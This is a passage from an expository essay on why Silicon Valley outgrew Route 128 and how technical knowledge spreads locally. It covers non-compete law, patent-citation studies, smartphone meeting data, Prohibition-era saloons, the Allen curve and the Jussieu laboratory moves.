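| Sales, by the end of the 1980s, of public companies founded in that decade | over $22 billion | $2 billion |

Route 128 still gained more than 50,000 jobs in those twenty years. It fell behind because Silicon Valley grew much faster and because few of Route 128's new firms became large.

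### Saxenian's explanation

Saxenian's *Regional Advantage* (1994), based on more than a hundred interviews, attributes the gap between the two regions to how their firms organised themselves and dealt with their neighbours. Silicon Valley firms specialised and bought what they needed from other specialists. Their engineers moved between companies often and met at trade associations and in bars such as Walker's Wagon Wheel in Mountain View. They swapped news of start-ups and technical breakthroughs even though their employers competed hard. According to San José State University's summary of the book, an engineer in Silicon Valley could solve a problem faster than someone who could only ask colleagues. Wilf Corrigan, who founded the chip company LSI Logic, told Saxenian that people thought of themselves as working for Silicon Valley rather than for one company.

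The big Boston firms made most of their parts and software themselves. They expected loyalty and secrecy, and their engineers tended to stay. Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC), the largest of them, treated people who left as outcasts. *Technological change and regional restructuring in Boston's route 128 area*, a separate study, also describes a region dominated by large, self-contained companies, with no tradition of close communication among specialised firms.

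Saxenian thinks the Boston model worked well while markets were stable, because a large firm could spread the cost of its factories over a large output. When computer technology began to change faster, the Boston firms were stuck with equipment and skills for products that fewer people wanted. A Californian firm could buy the latest component from a neighbour, and its engineers had often heard about it before it went on sale.

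### Two pairs of companies

Much of the published case rests on two comparisons. Apollo, near Boston, pioneered the engineering workstation, a powerful desktop computer for designers, in 1980. Sun Microsystems started in California two years later with what most people considered an inferior machine. Apollo designed its own processor and operating system, so its computers were incompatible with everyone else's. Sun used UNIX, an operating system that ran on many makers' machines, bought nearly all its components, and gave its specifications to suppliers and competitors. Its workstations sold for half the price of Apollo's. It brought out four generations of major products in its first five years, so by the time a rival could copy one, Sun was selling the next. Apollo fell behind in 1987, and Hewlett-Packard (HP) bought it in 1989.

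Sun's success is good evidence for open standards and specialised suppliers, but weak evidence about the role of engineers' conversations. Sun deliberately published its specifications, partly because customers did not want to depend on one supplier. Apollo did not fail for lack of information either. MIPS, a Silicon Valley chip designer, offered it an advanced processor, but Apollo's managers turned it down. In 1986 they put 30 per cent of the research budget into a chip of their own, which turned out no faster than the one they could have bought two years earlier.

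Saxenian also compares HP and DEC. Each sold about $13 billion of electronics in 1990, but HP earned $771 million and DEC lost $95 million. At the start of the 1980s HP made about as much in-house as DEC did, so a long history in Silicon Valley had not by itself made it open. It then outsourced much of its metalwork and plastics and made its own circuit divisions compete with outside suppliers. In 1987 it let Weitek, a tiny firm that designed very fast chips, use its chip factory. HP's engineers had realised that Weitek's usual manufacturer was slowing the chips down, and their suggestion led to the deal, but a three-year contract governed what the two firms shared.

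DEC also had people in Palo Alto, and their experience comes closest to a test of location because they worked for the same company. Tom Furlong, who ran a DEC workstation division in Massachusetts before moving west in 1985, said that bringing a new workstation to market took twice as long on the East Coast and needed many more people. In Massachusetts he had to rely on DEC's own departments, while in California he could use outside suppliers. But the Palo Alto group was also far from headquarters and its meetings, so part of its advantage may have come from independence within DEC rather than from the region.

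DEC's laboratory in Palo Alto developed advanced processor and UNIX technology in the early 1980s, but headquarters virtually ignored the work and kept selling its profitable older line. According to insiders, the laboratory did more for Sun and MIPS than for DEC, because its results quickly spread through technical papers and local industry forums. This openness helped the region but also strengthened DEC's competitors. A firm that cannot use its own results gains nothing by keeping them secret, and it gains little by sharing them unless it can use what it hears in return.

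Some of Saxenian's sources had reasons to criticise DEC. Joe DeNucci, who said its Massachusetts staff believed they were at the centre of the universe, had become a vice president at MIPS. Furlong still worked for DEC when she spoke to him, but in its Palo Alto group. Saxenian acknowledges that a few companies cannot represent two whole regions. She also chose the pairs of firms knowing which one in each had done better. A wider check would count the Silicon Valley firms that talked freely and failed, and the secretive ones that did well.

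Saxenian's measure of self-sufficiency has a similar problem. She uses sales per employee, reasoning that a company that buys its parts needs fewer people for the same sales. In 1990, Sun had sales of $214,600 per employee and DEC had $104,400. But a company whose products are selling badly also has low sales per employee, and the Boston firms on her list were in trouble by then.

### Money, defence and the first industries

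Lower costs do not explain Silicon Valley's lead. In the 1980s, land and offices cost more there than around Boston, and wages were higher. Saxenian found no significant difference in tax rates.

Another explanation for Boston's decline is that its firms depended more on military contracts, so cuts in defence spending hit them harder. Saxenian replies that the Massachusetts electronics industry turned down in 1984, when the value of the region's military contracts was still rising. The timing supports her, but defence work may also have shaped the region's habits long before the downturn, since people who spend years on classified projects learn not to discuss them. In that case, some of the secrecy Saxenian blames for the decline came from the firms' customers. Silicon Valley did defence work too, though. Its largest private employer was Lockheed's missile business, and Route 128's was the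 military contractor Raytheon.

Northern California also had more venture capital, which is money that investors put into young companies in return for a share of them. In the 1980s firms there received about $9 billion, while firms in Massachusetts received about $3 billion. Investors sent money out of Massachusetts, where firms received only 75 per cent of the venture capital raised there, and into northern California, where firms received 130 per cent of the amount raised locally. The extra money must have helped Californian start-ups grow. But investors go where they expect the best returns, so the money may have been as much a result of Silicon Valley's success as a cause.

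Kenney and von Burg (1999), in *Technology, Entrepreneurship and Path Dependence*, trace the difference back to what each region first made. William Shockley, a co-inventor of the transistor, moved to Palo Alto and gave the region an early start in semiconductors. Chips go into almost every kind of electronic product, so each new use created openings for new firms. Route 128's minicomputers led to far fewer new products. On this view, Silicon Valley had more start-ups because it happened to start with a technology that had more uses, and that chance start could also have produced the job-hopping and the open talk.

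Saxenian (1999), in *Comment on Kenney and von Burg, 'Technology, Entrepreneurship and Path Dependence'*, calls it hindsight to explain Silicon Valley's success by its chip expertise, since Boston had chip expertise too. Transitron, a Route 128 chip maker founded by people from Bell Labs, lost its lead in the 1950s to newer firms such as Fairchild in California. DEC later designed a state-of-the-art processor. She asks why Boston did not make more of what it knew. She also notes that Silicon Valley went on to do well in software and Internet services, which are not branches of the chip industry. East Coast research laboratories were historically larger and better funded than California's, she adds, but they routinely forbade their researchers to discuss their work.

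Saxenian's newest example was computer networking. In the early 1990s the Boston area had many networking start-ups, some with a larger market share than their Californian competitors, but by the middle of the decade three Silicon Valley firms, Cisco, 3Com and Ascend, dominated the field. Saxenian suggests that Cabletron, which made its products in-house in New Hampshire and avoided partners, was late to market because of its secrecy. But she also mentions Chipcom, which had deliberately built an open organisation with outside partners. It too missed an important change in network technology, and it could not match the Californians' marketing or pace of risk-taking. Perhaps one open firm can do little in a closed region, or perhaps openness mattered less than the many experienced investors and managers Silicon Valley had because of its earlier success in chips.

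### The law on changing jobs

Employers' use of lawsuits also differed between the regions. In a passage quoted in *Noncompete-clause tyranny* (Providence Business News), Saxenian wrote that early attempts in Silicon Valley to sue departing employees were slow or produced no result, and that most firms came to accept high turnover. Data General, a leading Boston minicomputer maker, repeatedly sued competitors and former employees. Saxenian saw this as a difference in business culture.

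Gilson (1999), in *The Legal Infrastructure of High Technology Industrial Districts*, attributes the difference between the two regions to the law. Massachusetts courts enforced non-compete clauses in employment contracts. A California statute voids any contract that stops a person from practising a lawful profession, trade or business. California courts have upheld the statute, and in 1971 they refused to let firms avoid it by writing another state's law into their contracts. Trade-secret law is much the same in every state, and it protects employers less well than a non-compete clause. To enforce the clause, a firm only has to show where a former employee works, while a trade-secret claim requires it to show what he told his new employer, which it can rarely do.

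California's rule against enforcing noncompete agreements dates from the nineteenth century, so Silicon Valley's culture cannot have produced it, which supports Gilson's argument. The Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, following Gilson, describes the rule as largely a historical accident.

California's rule against non-compete clauses also solves a problem that firms would struggle to solve themselves. Each firm wants to keep its own engineers and hire its rivals', so each has a reason to use the clauses whatever the others do. But if they all use them, none can hire the people it wants. This resembles von Hippel's know-how dilemma, except that in California firms don't have the choice. The drawback is that a firm may train its engineers less, or share less with them, if they can easily leave for a competitor.

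### Job-hopping in computer clusters

*Job-Hopping in Silicon Valley* (Fallick, Fleischman and Rebitzer, 2006) tested whether people changed jobs more often in Silicon Valley than elsewhere. It used the Current Population Survey, the US government's monthly household survey, to measure how often people in the 20 largest metropolitan areas changed employers. College-educated men in Silicon Valley's computer industry did so more often than those in computer clusters outside California.

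Computer workers in California's other clusters changed jobs about as often as those in Silicon Valley, which fits an explanation based on the state's non-compete law better than one based on the valley's culture. Outside the computer industry, however, Californians changed jobs no more often than people elsewhere, so the law alone does not produce job-hopping. It may matter only where rival firms badly want each other's people, as they do when technology changes quickly. Fallick and colleagues warn that they have no direct evidence that the law caused the higher rate of job changes among California's computer workers, and that local culture might also have contributed.

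### Michigan's accident

Michigan provides better evidence on the law, because its rule changed while most other things stayed the same. A 1905 statute had made non-compete clauses void there, much as in California. In March 1985 the legislature repealed it as part of a reform of competition law, apparently without anyone noticing. Marx, Strumsky and Fleming (2008), in *Mobility, Skills, and the Michigan Noncompete Experiment*, found more than twenty pages of legislative analysis of the bill, none of which gave non-competes as a reason for it. A Michigan labour lawyer told them that the change came "out of the blue", and another that "we backed our way into it". Less than two years later, partly to fill the gap, the legislature passed a law that kept the clauses enforceable but limited them to reasonable terms.

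It matters that the law changed by accident, because employers might otherwise have lobbied for the change just when they were losing staff. Mobility would then have been unusually high before the change and might have fallen afterwards anyway.

Marx and colleagues used several decades of patent records, which show when an inventor who patented for one company later files for another. They compared Michigan's inventors with those in other states that did not enforce non-compete clauses, before and after 1985. Suppose the share of inventors who changed employer fell from 10 to 9 per cent in Michigan while it rose from 10 to 11 per cent in the other states. The estimated effect of the law would be a fall of two percentage points, because Michigan's share fell by one point when it would otherwise have been expected to rise by one. This method, called differences-in-differences, removes the effect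 of anything that influenced all the states alike. It does not remove the effect of a shock that hit only Michigan, such as trouble in the car industry, so the researchers controlled for that separately.

Inventors in Michigan moved less once employers could enforce noncompete clauses. The drop was largest among inventors whose skills were specific to their firm and among specialists in narrow fields. A programmer can take a job in an unrelated industry without breaking his contract, but a speech-recognition specialist's likely employers are nearly all competitors of his current one. The clauses thus mainly held back the people whose know-how rivals would most want. These findings rest on patent records, which miss engineers who never patent and show a move only once the inventor patents again.

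*Regional Technological Dynamism and Noncompete Clauses* (2016) used the same change and found that technical workers in Michigan became more likely to switch industries than similar workers in other states. Those who switched earned less, which suggests that their skills were worth less in their new jobs. Fewer people moved into new types of work. Other research on the Michigan change found that noncompete clauses drive skilled workers to states that do not enforce them, especially those who collaborate more and whose work has more influence. California would be an obvious destination. If these workers moved there, some of Silicon Valley's gain came at the expense of other states, and a national ban on the clauses would not give every region the same boost.

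About 38 per cent of American workers have signed a non-compete clause at some point in their careers. In April 2024 the Federal Trade Commission, a competition regulator, adopted a nationwide rule against nearly all such clauses, but a federal judge in Texas struck it down that August, before it took effect. The Commission dropped its appeal in September 2025. State law therefore still governs non-competes, and researchers still have to compare states to study their effects.

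### What the comparison can show about talk

These tests measure whether people changed jobs, not whether engineers talked. The two are hard to separate, because job moves leave engineers with contacts at other firms, and the Aalborg engineers with non-compete clauses were less likely to report a contact. If non-compete clauses have the same effect elsewhere, California's law may have produced many of the conversations Saxenian heard about, and she and Gilson may be describing different stages of the same process.

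The regions' first industries could also have affected how much people talked. DEC designed its own chips, wrote its own software and employed almost a fifth of Route 128's high-tech workers, so its engineers had less reason to phone someone outside the company and fewer other employers to move to. HP, Silicon Valley's largest civilian employer, had only 8 per cent of the high-tech workers there.

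Talk between engineers, job moves, law and starting industry could each explain some of the difference in growth between the two regions. Studying the same two regions in more detail cannot show how much each contributed. That would require comparing many regions, or studying one where a single condition changed, as the law did in Michigan. The company histories support the narrower conclusion that Apollo and DEC were hurt by ignoring technology that outsiders offered them or their own employees had developed. Both companies knew about the technology, so better-connected engineers would have helped only if their managers had listened.

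## Does knowledge spread locally through talk or through job moves?

Job moves probably carry much of the know-how that stays within a region, and talk seems to add some too. Economists have studied the question mainly through patent citations, which roughly show who built on whose work. Because there are thousands of patents from many places, economists can run tests that a comparison of Silicon Valley with Route 128 doesn't allow.

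### Matching citations with controls

Applicants for American patents must list the earlier inventions they know to be relevant. Counting how many of these come from nearby is not enough to show that knowledge spreads locally. Chip patents, for example, mostly cite other chip patents, and many chip inventors live in Silicon Valley, so patents there would often cite each other even if neighbours never spoke.

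Jaffe, Trajtenberg and Henderson (1993), in *Geographic Localization of Knowledge Spillovers as Evidenced by Patent Citations*, found a way to subtract the effect of industries being geographically concentrated. They took American patents from 1975 and 1980 that belonged to universities, leading companies and other companies, and collected the later patents that cited them. They excluded cases where an owner cited its own patent, since a firm's laboratories are often in one place. They matched each remaining citing patent with a control, a patent from the same broad technology class and about the same date that did not cite the original. Then they compared how often the citing patents and the controls came from the original patent's metropolitan area. The rate among the controls estimates the effect of industry concentration, and any excess among the citing patents is the estimated local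 flow of knowledge.

In all six groups of patents, a larger share of the citing patents than of the controls came from the same metropolitan area as the patent they were matched to. The gap was smallest for the leading companies' 1975 patents, at 4.5 per cent against 1.3, and largest for the other companies' 1975 patents, at 8.7 per cent against 1.2. Neighbours were therefore several times as likely to cite a patent as the concentration of industry would predict. But more than nine citations in ten came from elsewhere, so most of the knowledge that ended up in a patent had travelled further. The local advantage also faded slowly as the patents aged.

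### The dispute over the controls

The result depends on whether the controls are in the same line of work as the citing patents. Suppose a technology class contains equal numbers of patents on memory chips and on chip casings, and that 40 per cent of the memory patents but none of the casing patents come from Silicon Valley. If memory patents cite other memory patents without regard to place, 40 per cent of the patents citing a Silicon Valley memory patent will come from Silicon Valley, compared with only 20 per cent of controls drawn from the whole class. That gap of 20 percentage points would look like local knowledge flow even though location had no effect on citations.

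Thompson and Fox-Kean (2005), in *Patent citations and the geography of knowledge spillovers*, argued that choosing controls from broad technology classes had inflated the original estimates. When they chose controls from much narrower classes, the strong state and metropolitan effects disappeared, but inventors still favoured citing patents from their own country about as much as before.

In a comment with the same title, Henderson, Jaffe and Trajtenberg (2005) praised the careful data collection but did not accept that it overturned their result. Narrow classes have problems too. Some citing patents have no match in a narrow class, so they drop out, and the ones that remain may not be typical. Also, if talk with neighbours draws several local inventors into the same small topic, the controls from that topic will be local too, and subtracting them removes part of the effect the researcher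 wants to measure.

Another way round this problem is to compare the citations that inventors supply with those that patent examiners add. Examiners find theirs by searching the subject, not by hearing about them from neighbours. Thompson (2006), in *Patent Citations and the Geography of Knowledge Spillovers*, found that citations supplied by American inventors were 25 per cent more likely than examiners' to match the state or metropolitan area of the citing patent. Both kinds of citation cover much the same technology, so this is good evidence that knowledge flows locally. It is not conclusive, because applicants sometimes leave out patents they know about for strategic reasons, and examiners then add them. Alcacer and Gittelman (2006) found that examiners' and applicants' citations were equally skewed towards nearby firms once they excluded firms citing themselves.

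Most later work supports a local effect. Murata and colleagues (2014), in *Localized Knowledge Spillovers and Patent Citations*, measured the distance between inventors instead of asking whether they lived inside the same boundary, and found local flows even with fairly narrow controls. *Knowledge spillovers and patent citations* follows four sets of patents, granted between 1976 and 2006, for ten years each. It uses several kinds of control, including some modelled on Thompson and Fox-Kean's, and reports local effects that grew after the 1980s. *The Paper Trail of Knowledge Spillovers* uses patent interferences instead of citations. In these proceedings, the American patent office decided between people who had claimed the same invention at nearly the same time. The rivals were between 1.4 and 4 times as likely as comparable pairs of inventors to live in the same area, presumably because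 they drew on the same local knowledge.

So knowledge probably does flow locally, although the estimated amount depends on how narrowly the researcher defines a field. None of this work shows how the knowledge reached the second inventor. He may have heard it over lunch, or his firm may have hired someone who already knew it.

### Following the inventors

Patents also name their inventors, so researchers can follow people from one employer to the next. Almeida and Kogut (1999) tracked the holders of important semiconductor patents in *Localization of Knowledge and the Mobility of Engineers in Regional Networks*. They found local citation in only some American chip regions, above all in Silicon Valley, and it was stronger where patent holders moved more often between local firms.

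This fits the view that engineers take know-how with them when they change jobs, and it counts somewhat against the idea that being close together is enough. But the comparison covers few regions, and Silicon Valley differs from the others in many ways besides how often engineers change jobs. A region where chip firms are growing fast will have both more hiring and more new work for neighbours to cite. The same pattern would appear if the movers' friends at other firms were passing on the know-how.

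Breschi and Lissoni, who had doubted in 2001 that engineers learn much from casual contacts, later tested the role of job moves and old colleagues. *Mobility of skilled workers and co-invention networks* (2009) repeated the matched-citation experiment with American inventors' applications to the European Patent Office in drugs, biotechnology and organic chemistry. They also looked for personal links between the two patents. An inventor who had patented for one firm and later for another linked the two firms directly. An inventor who had stayed put but had once shared a patent with someone now at the other firm linked them through that person. Longer chains of shared patents counted as weaker links.

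Once Breschi and Lissoni allowed for these links, living close together made much less difference to who cited whom. Their explanation is that researchers who change employers seldom move to another part of the country, so their know-how stays in the region, along with the people they have worked with.

Whether knowledge spreads through talk or through job moves affects whether the source firm has been robbed. A new employer pays for a recruit's knowledge through his salary, and his old firm could have bid to keep him. Breschi and Lissoni therefore question whether these local flows should count as spillovers. Their argument is weaker for links through former co-inventors, since old colleagues can talk on the phone without anyone paying.

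For the same reason, their result does not show that knowledge spreads through job moves rather than talk. Many of the links in their data join former colleagues who now work for different firms, and so did most of the contacts that engineers in Aalborg reported. The finding weighs against the idea that know-how spreads to anyone who happens to be in a region, but it is compatible with a lot of talk between former colleagues. Shared patents may also partly reflect that two people work on the same narrow topic, which would bring back Thompson and Fox-Kean's problem in a new form. On the other hand, patents miss friends who never invented anything together, such as classmates, and some of the remaining effect of distance may come from them.

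Inventors who leave a region provide a cleaner test of whether old ties matter. Agrawal, Cockburn and McHale (2006), in *Gone but not forgotten*, found that knowledge flowed back to an inventor's former home about 50 per cent more than if he had never lived there. Since he no longer met people there by chance, those who had known him were apparently still following his work or talking to him.

### Phones in Silicon Valley

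Patents record what inventors cite and where they work, but not whom they meet. In *The Returns to Face-to-Face Interactions*, Atkin, Chen and Popov (2022) used location data from smartphone apps, collected between September 2016 and November 2017, to measure meetings. They treated a phone as belonging to a worker at a patenting firm if it was detected in the firm's building during at least 20 different hours in a month. They identified about 51,500 workers this way, at 18,360 offices within 50 miles of Stanford University.

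They counted a meeting whenever workers from two buildings each spent at least ten minutes of the same half-hour in the same grid square, about 150 metres across. For each pair of offices, they divided the number of meetings by the number that could have happened while the phones were visible. Two offices with 10,000 chances to meet and 20 meetings would have a meeting rate of 0.2 per cent. They then compared this rate with how often the offices cited each other in patent applications from March 2017 to May 2018.

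Offices whose workers met more often also cited each other more, but the meetings may not have caused the citations. An engineer who comes across a useful patent may arrange to meet its inventor. Atkin and colleagues therefore used the movements of the offices' neighbours to find a reason for two offices' workers to meet that had nothing to do with their research.

For a pair of firms such as Apple and Google, Atkin and colleagues looked at other firms within a kilometre of each. They kept only pairs of neighbours from industries that neither cited nor supplied each other, such as a designer of medical equipment and a caterer. If people from two such neighbours often turn up in the same places, the cause is probably the layout of roads, homes and restaurants, which will also bring Apple's and Google's people together, whatever they are working on. They then used only the part of Apple and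 Google's meeting rate that the neighbours' movements could predict, a technique called instrumental variables. They ignored the neighbours' encounters within five kilometres of either office, in case a firm had chosen its site, or a café had opened, with such meetings in mind. They also controlled for distance, driving time and differences in the workers' income and education, so the estimate compares pairs of offices that are equally far apart.

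On this estimate, a quarter fewer meetings would mean 7.9 per cent fewer citations between Silicon Valley offices. This is a change in the number of citations, whereas the gap that Jaffe and colleagues found between cities is the difference between the percentage of citing patents that were local and the percentage of controls that were, so the two are not directly comparable, although Atkin and colleagues call them similar. Distance is a more useful comparison. In a simpler version of the analysis, without the neighbours, allowing for meetings removed about 62 per cent of the apparent effect of distance on citations.

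Atkin and colleagues also checked whether job moves explained the result. Offices whose people met more often exchanged more workers, but the estimated effect of meetings did not change when the researchers controlled for the number of phones that switched from one office to the other. Of the studies here, this one comes closest to comparing talk with job moves.

However, the check covers only 15 months and only the phones in the sample. A colleague who left three years earlier would not count as a move, though an engineer might well stop to talk to him in a coffee queue. Atkin and colleagues think that most of the useful chance encounters were between former colleagues or classmates, not strangers. Their result is therefore evidence that meetings matter beyond recent job changes, but it does not show that meetings would matter in a place where people had never changed jobs.

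Atkin and colleagues also tested whether chance or planned meetings were responsible. Because they could not tell the two apart on a map, they compared neighbours' encounters during working hours with those in the evening or at weekends. Encounters during working hours should better reflect how easy it is to arrange a business meeting, so the two sets should give different results if planned meetings were driving the effect. The results did not differ significantly. The researchers take this as support for chance meetings, although failing to detect a difference is fairly weak evidence that there is none.

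A "meeting" in the data may be two strangers at opposite ends of a shopping mall, with no record of whether they spoke. Fewer than 0.2 per cent of the pairs of offices cited each other at all, so the estimate rests on rare events, and it mostly concerns whether one office cites another, not how often. Moving the meetings a year earlier, or to the same period as the citations, gave broadly similar results. The finding therefore doesn't depend much on the timing used, but the study also cannot show that the meetings came first. It also cannot show whether the meetings led to additional citations or merely shifted them from one firm to another.

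### Saloons under Prohibition

Laws that close the places where people talk provide a different kind of test. Many US states banned alcohol before national Prohibition began in 1920, and many counties in those states had already been dry for years. A state ban therefore closed saloons in the wet counties but changed little in the dry ones. Andrews (2021), in *Bar Talk*, compared patenting in the two groups before and after the bans, the same approach that Marx and colleagues used for Michigan's non-compete law.

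The saloon was a plausible place for technical talk. The most common occupations among inventors in 1910 included labourer, machinist and carpenter, and these men drank after work with others in their trade from different firms. Some saloons had names such as "Mechanics' Exchange". Andrews kept only counties that had been wet or dry for at least five years, to avoid confusing the effect of the ban with a change in local attitudes. In his main sample, he also required each county's vote in the state referendum to match its wet or dry status.

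Patenting in the formerly wet counties fell by 8 to 18 per cent a year compared with the dry ones, depending on the sample and the measure. In the main sample, the rate fell by about 3.7 patents per million people, from a base of 24. Most of the fall came in the first three years, and patenting returned to its earlier trend within four to six years. By then people had found other places to meet, including illegal bars.

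The drop in patenting was concentrated among people who used saloons. Women, who rarely did, patented as much as before, and the gap between men and women narrowed by about 14 per cent. Patents by people with Irish or German surnames fell by about 9 per cent. Patents by people with Scandinavian, Jewish, Greek or Italian surnames, who did less of their drinking in public, fell by 1.4 per cent, which could easily have been chance. Patenting also fell less in counties with more restaurant workers, which had more places to talk without drinking. State referendums on Prohibition that failed had no effect on patenting, which suggests that the closures mattered rather than the politics around them. The lack of alcohol doesn't seem to explain the drop either, since patenting fell no further in states that also banned drinking at home.

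After the saloons closed, patents by one person fell by about as much as patents by several, so inventors seem to have lost ideas as well as collaborators. When patenting recovered, inventors in the formerly wet counties were more likely to work with new people, and they patented in new fields.

However, Andrews measured how much each county invented, not what passed from one firm to another. Saloons also held mail, often had the neighbourhood's first telephone, and served as "informal employment bureaus" where men heard about work, so closing them may have slowed job moves between local firms too. Andrews found no sign that people left the formerly wet counties in unusual numbers, but migration figures would miss a machinist who moved to a competitor in the same town. The timing is another difficulty, since many of the state bans came during or shortly before the First World War. The results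 were similar when Andrews dropped the war years. When he kept only states that had voted for a ban by 1912, the estimated fall in invention was larger but very imprecise, because few states were left.

### Telling the two apart

To separate the effects of talk and job moves, a researcher would have to match records of meetings with full career histories and compare engineers who meet often but never shared an employer with former colleagues who seldom meet. If meetings in the first group led to few citations, job moves would be the underlying cause of most local knowledge flows, even those that happen through talk.

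The difference affects how a firm can protect its know-how. If talk depends on old ties, each engineer who leaves creates a channel that stays open for years, and a non-compete clause may prevent leaks more effectively than a rule against talking to competitors. If chance encounters spread know-how even without old ties, leakage also depends on the firm's location and its engineers' habits, which a contract can do less to control.

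The effects in the table are in different units, so their sizes do not rank the channels.

| Study | Channel measured | Size of effect | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jaffe and colleagues | Any local flow that leads to a citation | 3.2 to 7.5 percentage points more local citations than among controls | Broad technology classes may exaggerate it |
| Thompson and Fox-Kean | The same, with narrower controls | No strong effect within the United States; national effect remains | Narrow controls may hide a real flow |
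| Almeida and Kogut | Moves of semiconductor patent holders between firms | More local citation where moves were more frequent, mainly in Silicon Valley | Few regions; growth could cause both |
| Breschi and Lissoni (2009) | Job moves and shared patents | Much smaller effect of distance once they allow for both | Links may partly reflect work on the same narrow topic |
| Atkin and colleagues | Workers in the same place at the same time | 7.9 per cent fewer citations if meetings fall by a quarter | Nobody knows who spoke; earlier job moves are missing |
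| Andrews | Talk in saloons | 8 to 18 per cent fewer patents, with recovery in four to six years | Counts patents, not flows between firms; saloons also helped men find jobs |

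## How quickly does technical talk fall off with distance?

Engineers in an organisation do most of their technical talking with people within a few dozen metres, and two whose desks are 50 metres apart may hardly ever discuss a technical problem. Thomas Allen, the MIT researcher whose study of Irish, Spanish and Mexican firms von Hippel cited, measured this in research laboratories and described it in his 1977 book *Managing the Flow of Technology*. (He is not the Robert Allen who studied the Cleveland ironmasters.) Managers and architects know the result as the Allen curve.

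### Counting conversations

The Allen curve plots the chance that two people talk about technical matters in a given week against the distance between their desks. To draw it, researchers have to ask people whom they talked to while they still remember. *A Field Experiment to Improve Communications in a Product Engineering Department* (Allen and Gerstberger, 1973) describes how Allen did this. Once a week, on a randomly chosen day, every engineer in a department received a page listing his colleagues' names and circled how many times he had talked with each of them that day. Both people in a conversation should have reported it, so the researchers could check one account against the other.

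Even close neighbours often do not talk technically every week. In Allen's lecture slides on MIT OpenCourseWare, the scale for the chance of weekly communication only goes up to 25 per cent. According to Allen, Tomlin and Hauptman (2008), in *Combining organisational and physical location to manage knowledge dissemination*, the chance of regular communication falls as the inverse square of distance:

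P(d) = k/d²

where d is the distance between two desks and k depends on how much people in that organisation talk. Doubling the distance cuts the chance to a quarter. Popular accounts often call the fall exponential, which is a different claim. An exponential curve that dropped to a quarter between 5 and 10 metres would drop to a quarter again with every further 5 metres. The table compares the two, assuming for illustration a 24 per cent chance at 5 metres.

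| Distance between desks | Inverse square | Exponential |
|---|---|---|
| 5 metres | 24% | 24% |
| 10 metres | 6% | 6% |
| 20 metres | 1.5% | 0.4% |
| 50 metres | 0.24% | about 0.0001% |

The inverse-square rule can't hold at very short distances, since with these numbers it gives a chance of 150 per cent at 2 metres. The curve never becomes completely flat, but it nearly does by about 50 metres, the distance beyond which accounts of Allen's work describe weekly technical contact as unlikely. In the example, moving a desk from 5 to 10 metres away lowers the chance by 18 percentage points, while moving it from 50 to 100 metres away lowers it by less than 0.2 points.

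In a large building, an engineer may have more distant contacts than the table suggests, even though any particular distant colleague is unlikely to be one of them. If desks are spread evenly over a floor, there are four times as many between 10 and 20 metres away as between 5 and 10 metres away, and under the inverse-square rule each of their occupants is a quarter as likely to talk to you. The two rings therefore supply the same number of weekly contacts, and so does the next one, from 20 to 40 metres. In practice, walls, stairs and the edge of the building limit the number of distant contacts.

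### Why a corridor is a long way

The usual explanation is that people meet their neighbours by chance and can ask them questions with almost no effort. An engineer with a small doubt will ask someone he can see, but he may not think it worth a walk to another floor, or know that anyone there has the answer. Allen and Gerstberger say that eye contact and shared equipment start such conversations. They thought product engineers especially needed these conversations, because no organised literature covers the problems of maintaining a product's quality.

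One study looked at an engineering department at a plant in Essex Junction that had one-person and two-person offices along a corridor. Engineers talked a lot with their office mates, perhaps with the person next door, and little with anyone further along. Then the company removed the walls and nearly all the desks, and the engineers worked wherever they liked at large round tables and laboratory benches.

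In the eight months after the change, the average engineer had 11.82 conversations a day with colleagues in the department, up from 8.04. The number of different colleagues he talked to rose from 3.56 to 6.30, although the department was shrinking for most of that time. Conversations with other departments rose for a few months, probably because visitors came to see the new office, and then fell back to their old level. Engineers who transferred in kept talking to their former departments for some months.

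The extra talk did not measurably improve the department's work, which other departments that used its services rated about the same before and after. The test is weak because only four of the original eleven raters were still in close enough contact to judge the work the second time, and some raters seemed jealous of the smart new office. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that more conversation always means more useful know-how.

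### Do people talk because they sit together?

People who work together usually sit together, so a curve of technical talk against distance in ordinary offices mixes the effect of distance with the effect of shared projects. It would slope downwards even if distance itself had no effect.

Allen's slides plot separate curves for pairs in the same department and pairs in different departments. They also show that two members of a department are less likely to talk the larger the department is. Allen and colleagues add that people at very close desks may still not communicate, and are unlikely to if they have no other connection. Distance thus affects whether people who have a reason to talk do so.

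The Essex Junction experiment addresses part of the problem, since the engineers and their work stayed much the same while the layout changed. But it followed fewer than twenty people, and the new office differed from the old one in much more than distance. A better test would follow many people whose neighbours change for reasons unrelated to their work.

### Asbestos in Paris

*Microgeography and the Direction of Inventive Activity* (Catalini, 2018) uses the Jussieu campus in Paris, a large university site built with asbestos, as such a test. France banned asbestos from public buildings after a 1996 report on its dangers, and from 1997 a separate public body organised its removal. Over 17 years, laboratories moved in five waves, often at short notice and with little say in where they went.

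Catalini matched 39,527 publications to the campus laboratories and worked out where each laboratory was in each year. He counted two laboratories as neighbours if they were in the same tower or the same connecting building. Laboratory moves made 383 pairs neighbours and separated 248 others.

In any one year, only 0.4 per cent of all pairs of laboratories published a paper together. After the moves put two laboratories in the same building, they became 3.5 times as likely to do so, compared with their own earlier rate and with other pairs in the same years. The increase began about two years after the move, a plausible time for new acquaintances to plan and finish a paper. Joint work did not rise before the move, though it probably would have if laboratories had used their influence to get space next to partners they already had in mind.

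A simpler comparison, between laboratories in the same building and other pairs, is misleading. Before the moves, laboratories in the same building were 2.75 times as likely to publish together. During the moves they were only 14 per cent more likely, a difference that could have been chance. Some of the earlier gap presumably came from laboratories that had chosen to be near their partners. But the later figure understates the effect of being neighbours, because new neighbours needed time to start working together and old partners who had been moved apart could carry on.

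Catalini found no significant fall in joint papers after separation, though the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a moderate one. He concludes that the main obstacle to collaboration is finding a partner, and that working from different buildings is a smaller one, although it may affect the quality of the work. He also reports that the increase came mostly from pairs whose earlier papers had little in common, as one would expect if similar laboratories already knew of each other from conferences and journals. However, the estimates for similar and dissimilar pairs are too imprecise to show that they differ.

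Catalini also compared the references that each pair of laboratories cited, leaving joint papers aside. The references of new neighbours became more alike after two years or more, and those of separated laboratories became less alike. This measure is closer to Allen's subject than joint papers are, because scientists choose co-authors deliberately but pick up much of what their neighbours are reading without trying.

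A short meeting can be enough to start a collaboration. Catalini cites an experiment in which Boudreau and colleagues randomly assigned scientists from the same university to spend 90 minutes in a room together. Pairs who had met this way were 75 per cent more likely to apply for a grant together.

### Twenty metres between start-ups

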